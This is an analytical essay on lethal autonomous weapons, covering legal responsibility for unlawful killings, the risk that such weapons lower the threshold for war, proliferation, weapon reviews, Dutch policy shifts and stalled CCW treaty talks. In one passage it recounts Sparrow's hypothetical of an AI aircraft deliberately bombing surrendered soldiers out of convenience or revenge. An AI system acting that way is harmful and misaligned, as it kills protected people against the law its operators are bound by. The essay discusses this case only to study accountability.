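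They also argued that proportionality requires human judgment, common sense and good faith, and that robots inherently lack these. If the law requires a human judge, no machine can comply, however few civilians it harms, but this is again the objection to letting a machine decide at all. If the law requires only the decision a reasonable commander would have reached, we have to test whether a machine can reach it. Schmitt's view was close to this second reading, since he held both people and machines to a standard of reasonableness, not perfection.

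### Four candidates for responsibility

Ekelhof and Struyk next asked who would answer for an unlawful killing, and ruled out the robot, the programmer, the manufacturer and the commander.

A court could not usefully punish the robot. Sharkey compared threatening to switch it off to threatening to break a washing machine's door for leaving stains. The victims would get no satisfaction, and an army that could blame the machine might take less care. Ekelhof and Struyk saw an early sign of this in an American drone strike in Yemen in December 2013, which killed at least 13 people on their way to a wedding. An official said the drone had mistaken them for an al-Qaeda convoy. But people operated that drone, so the case shows that officials can blame a machine even when a person made the decision.

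Programmers escape responsibility for a weapon's mistakes because they work in large teams. A program may have millions of lines, nobody on the team knows all of it, and its parts can interact in untested ways. The weapon may also meet enemy robots running secret software, and then no one can predict what either side's machines will do.

The manufacturer assembles parts from many suppliers and cannot control the weapon after selling it. Someone may hack, damage or misuse it, and the manufacturer can protect itself by warning the buyer of the weapon's limits. The commander did not order an attack on the particular target. Ekelhof and Struyk argued that a commander cannot have sufficient control over an algorithm that nobody can test for every circumstance and that an enemy may jam or deceive. They concluded that it would be impossible to hold anyone sufficiently accountable.

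### What they took from Sparrow

Much of this argument comes from the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom Ekelhof and Struyk cite at several points. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow imagined an aircraft with advanced artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers it knows have laid down their weapons. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too much of a burden, or it may want revenge for destroyed robots. Sparrow asked whether we should try the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine.

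Sparrow argued that blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He thought it would also be unfair to blame the officer, who did not control the machine's choice, and that the machine itself cannot suffer in the way that punishment requires. He held that a war can be just only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it, since otherwise we treat our enemies like vermin. He therefore thought using such machines was wrong.

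But Sparrow did not rule out holding someone responsible. An army could decide that the commanding officer answers for whatever the machine does. Letting everyone off would be unfair to the dead, but an officer held responsible in this way would unfairly take the blame for a choice that somebody or something else had made.

Sparrow wrote that an autonomous agent's actions originate in it "and reflect their ends", meaning that the agent has goals of its own. Ekelhof and Struyk left out the part about goals. Sparrow also excused manufacturers who disclose a weapon's limits, because the people who send it into battle then take on the responsibility. Ekelhof and Struyk excused the manufacturer for the same reason, but also excused the commander.

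Their account of the robot is inconsistent. When they discuss morality, they describe it as a machine that runs algorithms and has no human judgment. They even say that a commander can use it out of revenge, which is true of any weapon. When they discuss responsibility, they say its autonomy excuses the commander. If the robot is a weapon, the person who launches it should answer for it, as an artillery officer does for shells that may miss. The robot's supposed independence is no excuse, though the officer can be blameless if nobody could have foreseen the error.

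Sparrow addressed this problem by comparing advanced robots to child soldiers, who make choices that their commanders do not control but are not mature enough to answer for them. A machine might likewise have enough of a will to excuse others but not enough to be guilty itself. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the same journal as Sparrow's paper, dismisses this kind of argument as based on an incoherent premise. Even if a machine could be in that position, a weapon that only matches sensor data to a target profile would not be, because it has no goals of its own. Sparrow accepted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray.

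### Which part of the gap survives

Schmitt's simpler objection is that people decide how to program the weapon and where to use it, so they answer for those decisions. A programmer who makes it commit war crimes is guilty of them. An operator is also guilty if he sends a weapon that can't recognise civilians into a place where civilians and fighters mix, as is a commander who orders such crimes or knowingly fails to stop them. States also remain liable. According to CNAS (2021), an American think tank, the members of the CCW agreed in 2019 that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use force. The agreement does not specify which human is responsible.

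Human Rights Watch accepted much of this in *Mind the Gap*. It granted that assigning responsibility to the state that used the weapon would be relatively easy, and that courts could convict anyone who deployed one intending to commit a crime. Its argument was about personal responsibility for killings that nobody intended. A crime requires both an act and a guilty mind. In these cases the robot, which has no mind, performs the act, and none of the people involved has a guilty intention.

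Under the existing rule of command responsibility, a superior is guilty over a subordinate's crime that he did not order if he knew or had reason to know of it and failed to prevent or punish it. Human Rights Watch found this rule poorly suited to robots because it applies only if the subordinate has committed a crime, which a robot can't do. The commander also may have no warning of what the weapon will attack, may be unable to stop it in time, and cannot punish it afterwards.

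These obstacles arise mostly from treating the robot as a soldier. Human Rights Watch replied that treating it as a weapon would not help, because an operator who did not foresee the civilian deaths would still lack criminal intent. That is correct, but a gunner whose shell malfunctions also lacks criminal intent. The law also judges proportionality by what the attacker reasonably expected, so some civilian deaths in every war are not crimes. Schmitt notes that an officer who expects five civilian deaths from a strike that causes fifteen has not broken the rule, so long as five was not excessive.

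The gap in civil law is also less specific to robots than it looks. Human Rights Watch showed that American law largely protects the armed forces and their suppliers from lawsuits over combat. In one of its examples, the families of passengers on the airliner that the Vincennes shot down could not sue the US government or the weapon's manufacturer. A human crew made that mistake, and the same immunity would have applied if a computer had fired, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not remove it. Human Rights Watch also considered paying victims without requiring proof of fault, but objected that compensation does not condemn or deter anyone.

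Some philosophers have proposed ways to assign blame in advance. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, proposes sharing it across the military chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough rank could accept responsibility for whatever the machines do, an arrangement they call a "blank check". A general who volunteers has less reason to complain of unfairness than Sparrow's officer. But few people who want the guilty party punished would be satisfied with punishing a willing general who did nothing wrong.

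A narrower gap in accountability remains. When a soldier deliberately shoots civilians, a court can try the soldier even if no superior had any warning. If a carefully tested robot takes the soldier's place and shoots the same people for a reason nobody foresaw, no one is guilty, and the robot may do it again before a commander learns enough to have a duty to stop it. Human Rights Watch argued in 2025 that AI makes this problem worse, because operators often cannot find out how a system reached its result and so cannot predict the next one.

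But a commander's ignorance can also count against him. Someone who sends a weapon into a crowded town without knowing how it will behave there has taken a serious risk with other people's lives, even if he hoped it would work. It is hard to prove criminal intent, and to decide who was at fault when the operator and the programmers blame each other. States could reduce both problems by making it an offence to deploy a weapon in this way and naming one officer who must approve any deployment. Human Rights Watch left open whether one unlawful killing should count as a warning about every weapon that runs the same software. States could decide that it does, which would oblige commanders to act after the first killing, though perhaps nobody would answer for that one.

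## Would these weapons spread and make war easier, and should they be banned in advance?

Several of Struyk's objections would apply even to weapons that never broke the laws of war. She and Ekelhof feared that governments would go to war more readily if machines did the fighting, and that the machines would soon reach other states and armed groups. These fears are also the main reason for banning the weapons in advance, since a weapon is hard to get rid of once many armies have it.

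### Wars that cost the attacker nothing

Ekelhof and Struyk argued that dead and wounded soldiers are a major restraint on democratic governments. Families grieve, broadcasters count the dead, and veterans come home injured or traumatised and describe what they saw. Politicians can lose votes as a result, as Ekelhof and Struyk thought happened over Vietnam and Iraq. If robots do the fighting, nobody dies on the attacker's side and no witnesses return. The public is then less attentive, parliament has less reason to challenge the government, and the government can more easily start or prolong a war.

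Much of this is also true of armed drones, which PAX did not want to ban. A drone pilot thousands of kilometres from the target is already in almost no danger. But every remotely piloted drone needs a crew, whose members can refuse orders, talk to journalists or suffer from what they have watched on a screen. Autonomy could let a government fight a much larger war with very few people involved. Ekelhof and Struyk made a similar point when they quoted the novelist Daniel Suarez, who warned that such weapons could concentrate power in very few hands.

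Their two examples, Vietnam and Iraq, suggest that casualties do more to end wars than to prevent them. American leaders sent troops to both countries knowing that some would die, and kept them there for years. The greater danger may therefore be that, without casualties, voters won't care enough to stop a war. The argument also holds only if the enemy can't hit back, because robots at the front do little to protect cities within range of enemy missiles. A lower threshold for war could sometimes be good, since a government might send machines to stop a massacre when it would not risk its soldiers.

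The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2016), a record of written questions and answers from the lower house of the Dutch parliament, includes a question from the Socialist Party about whether autonomous weapons would lower the threshold for using force. The foreign and defence ministers avoided the question, replying that new weapons have always appeared and that what matters is whether they are lawful. But in 2021 the government's advisers, who had earlier opposed a ban, wrote that they expected autonomous weapons to lower the threshold.

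Ekelhof and Struyk also expected governments to hide such wars. They pointed to American drone strikes in Pakistan, which the CIA long refused to acknowledge, and imagined insect-sized weapons that could kill someone without anyone being able to prove who sent them. A person can also fly a small drone anonymously, but a weapon without an operator needs no radio link that investigators could trace.

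Ekelhof and Struyk also used evidence from drones to argue that the weapons would provoke hatred and revenge. A 2012 report from the law schools of Stanford and New York University found that the constant presence of drones caused anxiety and trauma among civilians in Pakistan. In Yemen, al-Qaeda had 200 to 300 members when American drone attacks began in December 2009, and more than 1,000 by 2012. They thought robots would cause even more anger, because sending them looks cowardly and suggests that the attacker does not think the mission is worth a soldier's life. Some of those attacked might then turn to terrorism against the attacker's civilians. But the Yemeni figures do not show that drones caused al-Qaeda's growth, since an uprising in 2011 also weakened the state. People on the ground usually can't see whether a drone has a remote pilot, so it is unclear how much autonomy would add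 to their fear.

### Cheap copies and unknown algorithms

Fear that rivals will develop autonomous weapons first could drive an arms race, but Ekelhof and Struyk thought any lead would be temporary because others would copy the technology. They cited Sharkey's estimate that such a weapon could cost as little as £250. To show that armed groups can acquire advanced weapons, they said Hezbollah had attacked an Israeli ship in 2006 with a drone supplied by Iran. That matched the first news reports, but Israel soon established that a missile had hit the ship. The example still supports their point, because an anti-ship missile is also an advanced weapon.

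Their claims about proliferation seem contradictory. They wrote that the intelligence needed for military systems is beyond rogue states and terrorists, who would probably manage only something primitive, such as a gun that fires at anyone who comes near. But they also wrote that the weapons would not be very hard to copy once somebody had developed them. Both claims can be true if the main difficulty is developing the software, because stolen software costs almost nothing to copy. In that case, it would make sense to stop advanced armies from developing it.

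The weakness of this reasoning is that armed groups do not need an army's software if civilian products will do. A program that recognises people in a video works just as well on a drone with a grenade attached. A treaty could still keep factories from producing finished weapons in large numbers and stop states from supplying them to their allies, but it could do little about a workshop that makes a few dozen. The crude gun may also be the worst of these weapons for civilians, because it does not distinguish them from fighters.

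Finally, Ekelhof and Struyk worried that autonomous weapons from different countries, each running secret software, would fight each other. Suppose two states patrol a disputed border with armed drones. One state's drone turns towards the other's to identify it, the second drone classifies the turn as an attack and fires, and more drones on both sides respond before any officer has looked at a screen. Sharkey feared that robots could start a war this way. This risk is a good reason for rivals to agree on limits, but a treaty would help only if both joined it.

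### Precedents for a ban

The closest precedent for what Struyk wanted is a 1995 protocol to the CCW. It forbids states to use or transfer lasers designed to blind people permanently, and states agreed on it before such weapons were in regular use. It still allows the lasers that armies use to measure distances and guide bombs, so states can ban one use of a technology without banning the technology itself. But armies gave up little by renouncing blinding lasers, and they expect much more from autonomy. Struyk also wanted the new treaty to ban development, which the protocol does not do.

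In November 2015, Gruiters and Struyk used cluster munitions as an example of what happens when states wait. Armies had used these weapons for decades before a treaty banned them, and the same was true of anti-personnel mines. Gruiters and Struyk quoted Frans Timmermans, a former Dutch foreign minister, who had said in 2012 that throughout military history the rules have lagged behind the weapons. A late ban can still do a lot of good, but the United States and Russia did not join either treaty. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the mine ban because of the threat from Russia.

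Opponents of a new treaty often point out that Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already obliges its members to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Ekelhof and Struyk objected that the article does not explain how to carry out these reviews or require states to publish them. According to the Red Cross guide they cited, only five states had set up a procedure, while France and Britain carried out reviews under instructions they had not released. The United States, which reviews its weapons although it is not a party to the protocol, showed how little a review may involve. Its lawyers had approved the Predator drone for surveillance and, separately, the Hellfire missile. When the air force put the missile on the drone, the lawyers decided the combination needed no new review.

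Gruiters and Struyk called it very naive to trust all states to test their weapons realistically against the law. Their view gained some support a few months later, when the Dutch ministers, who favoured reviews, told the Tweede Kamer that the types of landmine and cluster bomb that are now illegal had passed such reviews. The ministers explained that no treaty banned these weapons at the time, and that a review covers only whether an army *can* use a weapon lawfully. Landmines can be lawful in a fenced and guarded field, and states banned them mainly because of how armies used them elsewhere. An autonomous weapon that is lawful in an empty desert would pass for the same reason. The Dutch procedure allows conditions to be attached to an approval, but these help only in countries that attach them. The ministers admitted that they had no complete picture of which countries carry out reviews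 at all.

### The Dutch case against a ban

In October 2015, two bodies that advise the Dutch government, the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) and the Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law (CAVV), advised against a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons. The government accepted their reasoning in *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert, 2016).

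The councils and the ministers did not want these weapons either. The ministers rejected them in advance because such weapons could not comply with international law. But if the weapons are already unlawful, a new treaty adds little. The councils expected people to keep meaningful control over autonomous weapons for at least ten years, and could not see why any state would want to give it up. They also thought a moratorium would be unworkable, because much of the knowledge behind the weapons has civilian uses and nobody could say in advance exactly which technology to cover. Only five of the CCW's 121 members had supported a moratorium at their latest meeting.

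The ministers also had military reasons for keeping autonomous weapons that remain under human control. Computers often react faster and more precisely than people, which can reduce the danger to soldiers and civilians, and Dutch troops had to expect opponents to use such weapons against them. Together these points make a strong argument, because a strict treaty signed only by cautious states would leave the weapons to the governments least likely to use them with care, while a treaty vague enough for everybody to sign would change nothing.

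Frans Osinga, an air commodore and professor at the Netherlands Defence Academy, took a similar view at the debate in The Hague in November 2017. According to Militaire Spectator, he said a ban was not an option because civilian companies were driving the technology, which he expected to take another 20 to 30 years to mature. But like Struyk, he worried that the weapons might be destabilising and spread to armed groups.

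Struyk had already given her main reply to the point about civilian technology in her opinion piece with Gruiters. She and Gruiters wrote that the technology for making chemical weapons also has civilian uses, yet states have banned these weapons worldwide. When the GreenLinks party put this to the ministers, they answered that the two cases are completely different. Chemical weapons consist of equipment and substances, and mainly concern the chemical and pharmaceutical industries. Autonomy is largely software, which is much harder to control at a border, and car makers, airlines, hospitals and banks all use it.

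The ministers were right that a ban would be hard to enforce. An inspector can find a stock of nerve gas, but a drone that needs human approval to fire may differ from one that doesn't by only a few lines of code. But Gruiters and Struyk were also right that a ban does not have to cover every technology that could go into a weapon. A treaty can forbid soldiers to launch a certain kind of weapon without regulating self-driving cars, and the mine ban works without a standing body of inspectors. The ministers' objection is therefore much stronger against a ban on development than against a ban on use.

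Gruiters and Struyk also disputed that there was plenty of time. They cited an open letter from that summer in which 3,000 researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics and 17,000 other signatories predicted that the weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades". At the debate, Struyk said that PAX did not believe autonomous weapons were inevitable. When Leon Kester, who researched autonomous systems at the Dutch institute TNO, assured the audience that people would not lose moral control, she answered that faith in technical solutions had not always worked out well. Her answer is true but very general. The report of the debate records no direct answer from her to Osinga's claim about civilian technology.

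### The government changes its mind

In 2021 the councils revised their advice and told the government to work actively for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The government accepted this recommendation in full in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2022), and promised to seek a ban internationally, for instance in a new protocol to the CCW. This was an important gain for Struyk's side, since in 2016 the same two ministries, Foreign Affairs and Defence, had called even a temporary halt undesirable.

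But the change was smaller than it sounds. The councils called their new advice "the importance of regulating and investing", and they thought the Netherlands needed partly autonomous weapons of its own, for example against hypersonic missiles, which are too fast for a person to react to in time. They also saw regulation mainly as a way to make existing law more concrete. The government wanted a definition narrow enough to exclude Goalkeeper and Patriot, and wanted the armed forces to be able to study fully autonomous weapons that an enemy might use. It still doubted that a treaty would be effective without the major military powers. It had accepted a ban on weapons it already considered unlawful, which falls well short of the comprehensive ban on development that Struyk had demanded.

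### Weapons on the battlefield

By the time the Dutch government changed its position, fully autonomous weapons may already have been in use. In 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied to the government in Tripoli had used drones to pursue retreating troops in Libya the year before. The panel named the Turkish Kargu-2 among the weapons used and wrote that these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. But it did not establish that any Kargu-2 had chosen a target by itself or killed anybody, and the manufacturer denied that the drone attacks without an operator's approval.

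In Ukraine, jamming gives both armies a strong reason to use drones that need no radio link. Some can follow a target on their own for the last part of the flight. Such a drone is a killer robot if its software picks the target, but closer to a guided missile if an operator picks it first. Outsiders who examine the wreckage usually can't tell whether the operator or the software chose, so the evidence about actual use is thin. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in a few cases in conflict zones, but not on a large scale.

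Even so, the councils and Osinga probably overestimated how much time there was, and the researchers who spoke of years seem to have been closer to the truth. The councils are hard to prove wrong, though, because there may never be a weapon that counts as fully autonomous under their "wider loop" standard of human control.

### Talks without a treaty

Support for new rules grew quickly after 2015. Twelve states told the CCW's April 2016 meeting that they wanted additional restrictions, and by November 2017, 22 had called for a ban. In December 2023, the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, to ask the Secretary-General for a report on states' views. A year later it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further consultations in New York. The resolutions are not binding, and many of the states that voted for them do not support a ban.

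The CCW moved much more slowly because any one of its 128 members can block an agreement. It set up a group of governmental experts, which began work in 2017. By 2022, the group's most tangible result was a list of eleven guiding principles. In 2023, members asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (UN, 2025), without deciding what sort of instrument it would be. According to a UN transcript, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that it had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

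The Review Conference that was to decide the next step met in Geneva that November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal failed. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News reports the same outcome. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority then backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the text was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not agreed on.

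The majority gave way repeatedly on the last night. The proposed protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft would still have had states negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions, but Russia reportedly objected to that wording too. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. States agreed only to elaborate an instrument by consensus by 2028, without deciding whether it will be binding. They also missed the deadline set by UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who had wanted them to start negotiating a treaty in 2026.

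Løvold concluded that states which want rules must seek them outside the CCW. Supporters of the bans on mines and cluster munitions did this when the CCW did not produce those bans, and it doesn't require Russia's agreement. Such a treaty might make autonomous weapons less respectable and discourage companies from producing them. It would do much less to slow the arms race, because the states that matter most to the race would not join.

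### Is a ban still pre-emptive?

Ekelhof and Struyk partly explained in 2014 why states would not act in time. They observed that governments are reluctant to give up a weapon that might put them ahead, and that nuclear powers became interested in a treaty only after more states had the bomb, when they wanted to keep others from getting it. They concluded that states should ban autonomous weapons before anyone had them. But if they were right about how governments behave, the leading military powers are least willing to agree to a ban at that stage. States did ban blinding lasers in advance, because armies could easily do without them.

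A treaty signed today would probably come too late to prevent the first use of autonomous weapons, if the reports of a few isolated cases are correct. It could still come before armies own them in large numbers, train soldiers around them and depend on the companies that make them. States banned landmines only after armies had laid tens of millions, so even a ban in 2028 would be early by comparison. "Preventive" would describe such a ban better than "pre-emptive", though "pre-emptive" may still fit a ban on some of the weapons that PAX wanted to ban in 2021, such as those that change their own critical settings during a mission. There is no public confirmation that any army has used one, though an army that had would be unlikely to announce it.
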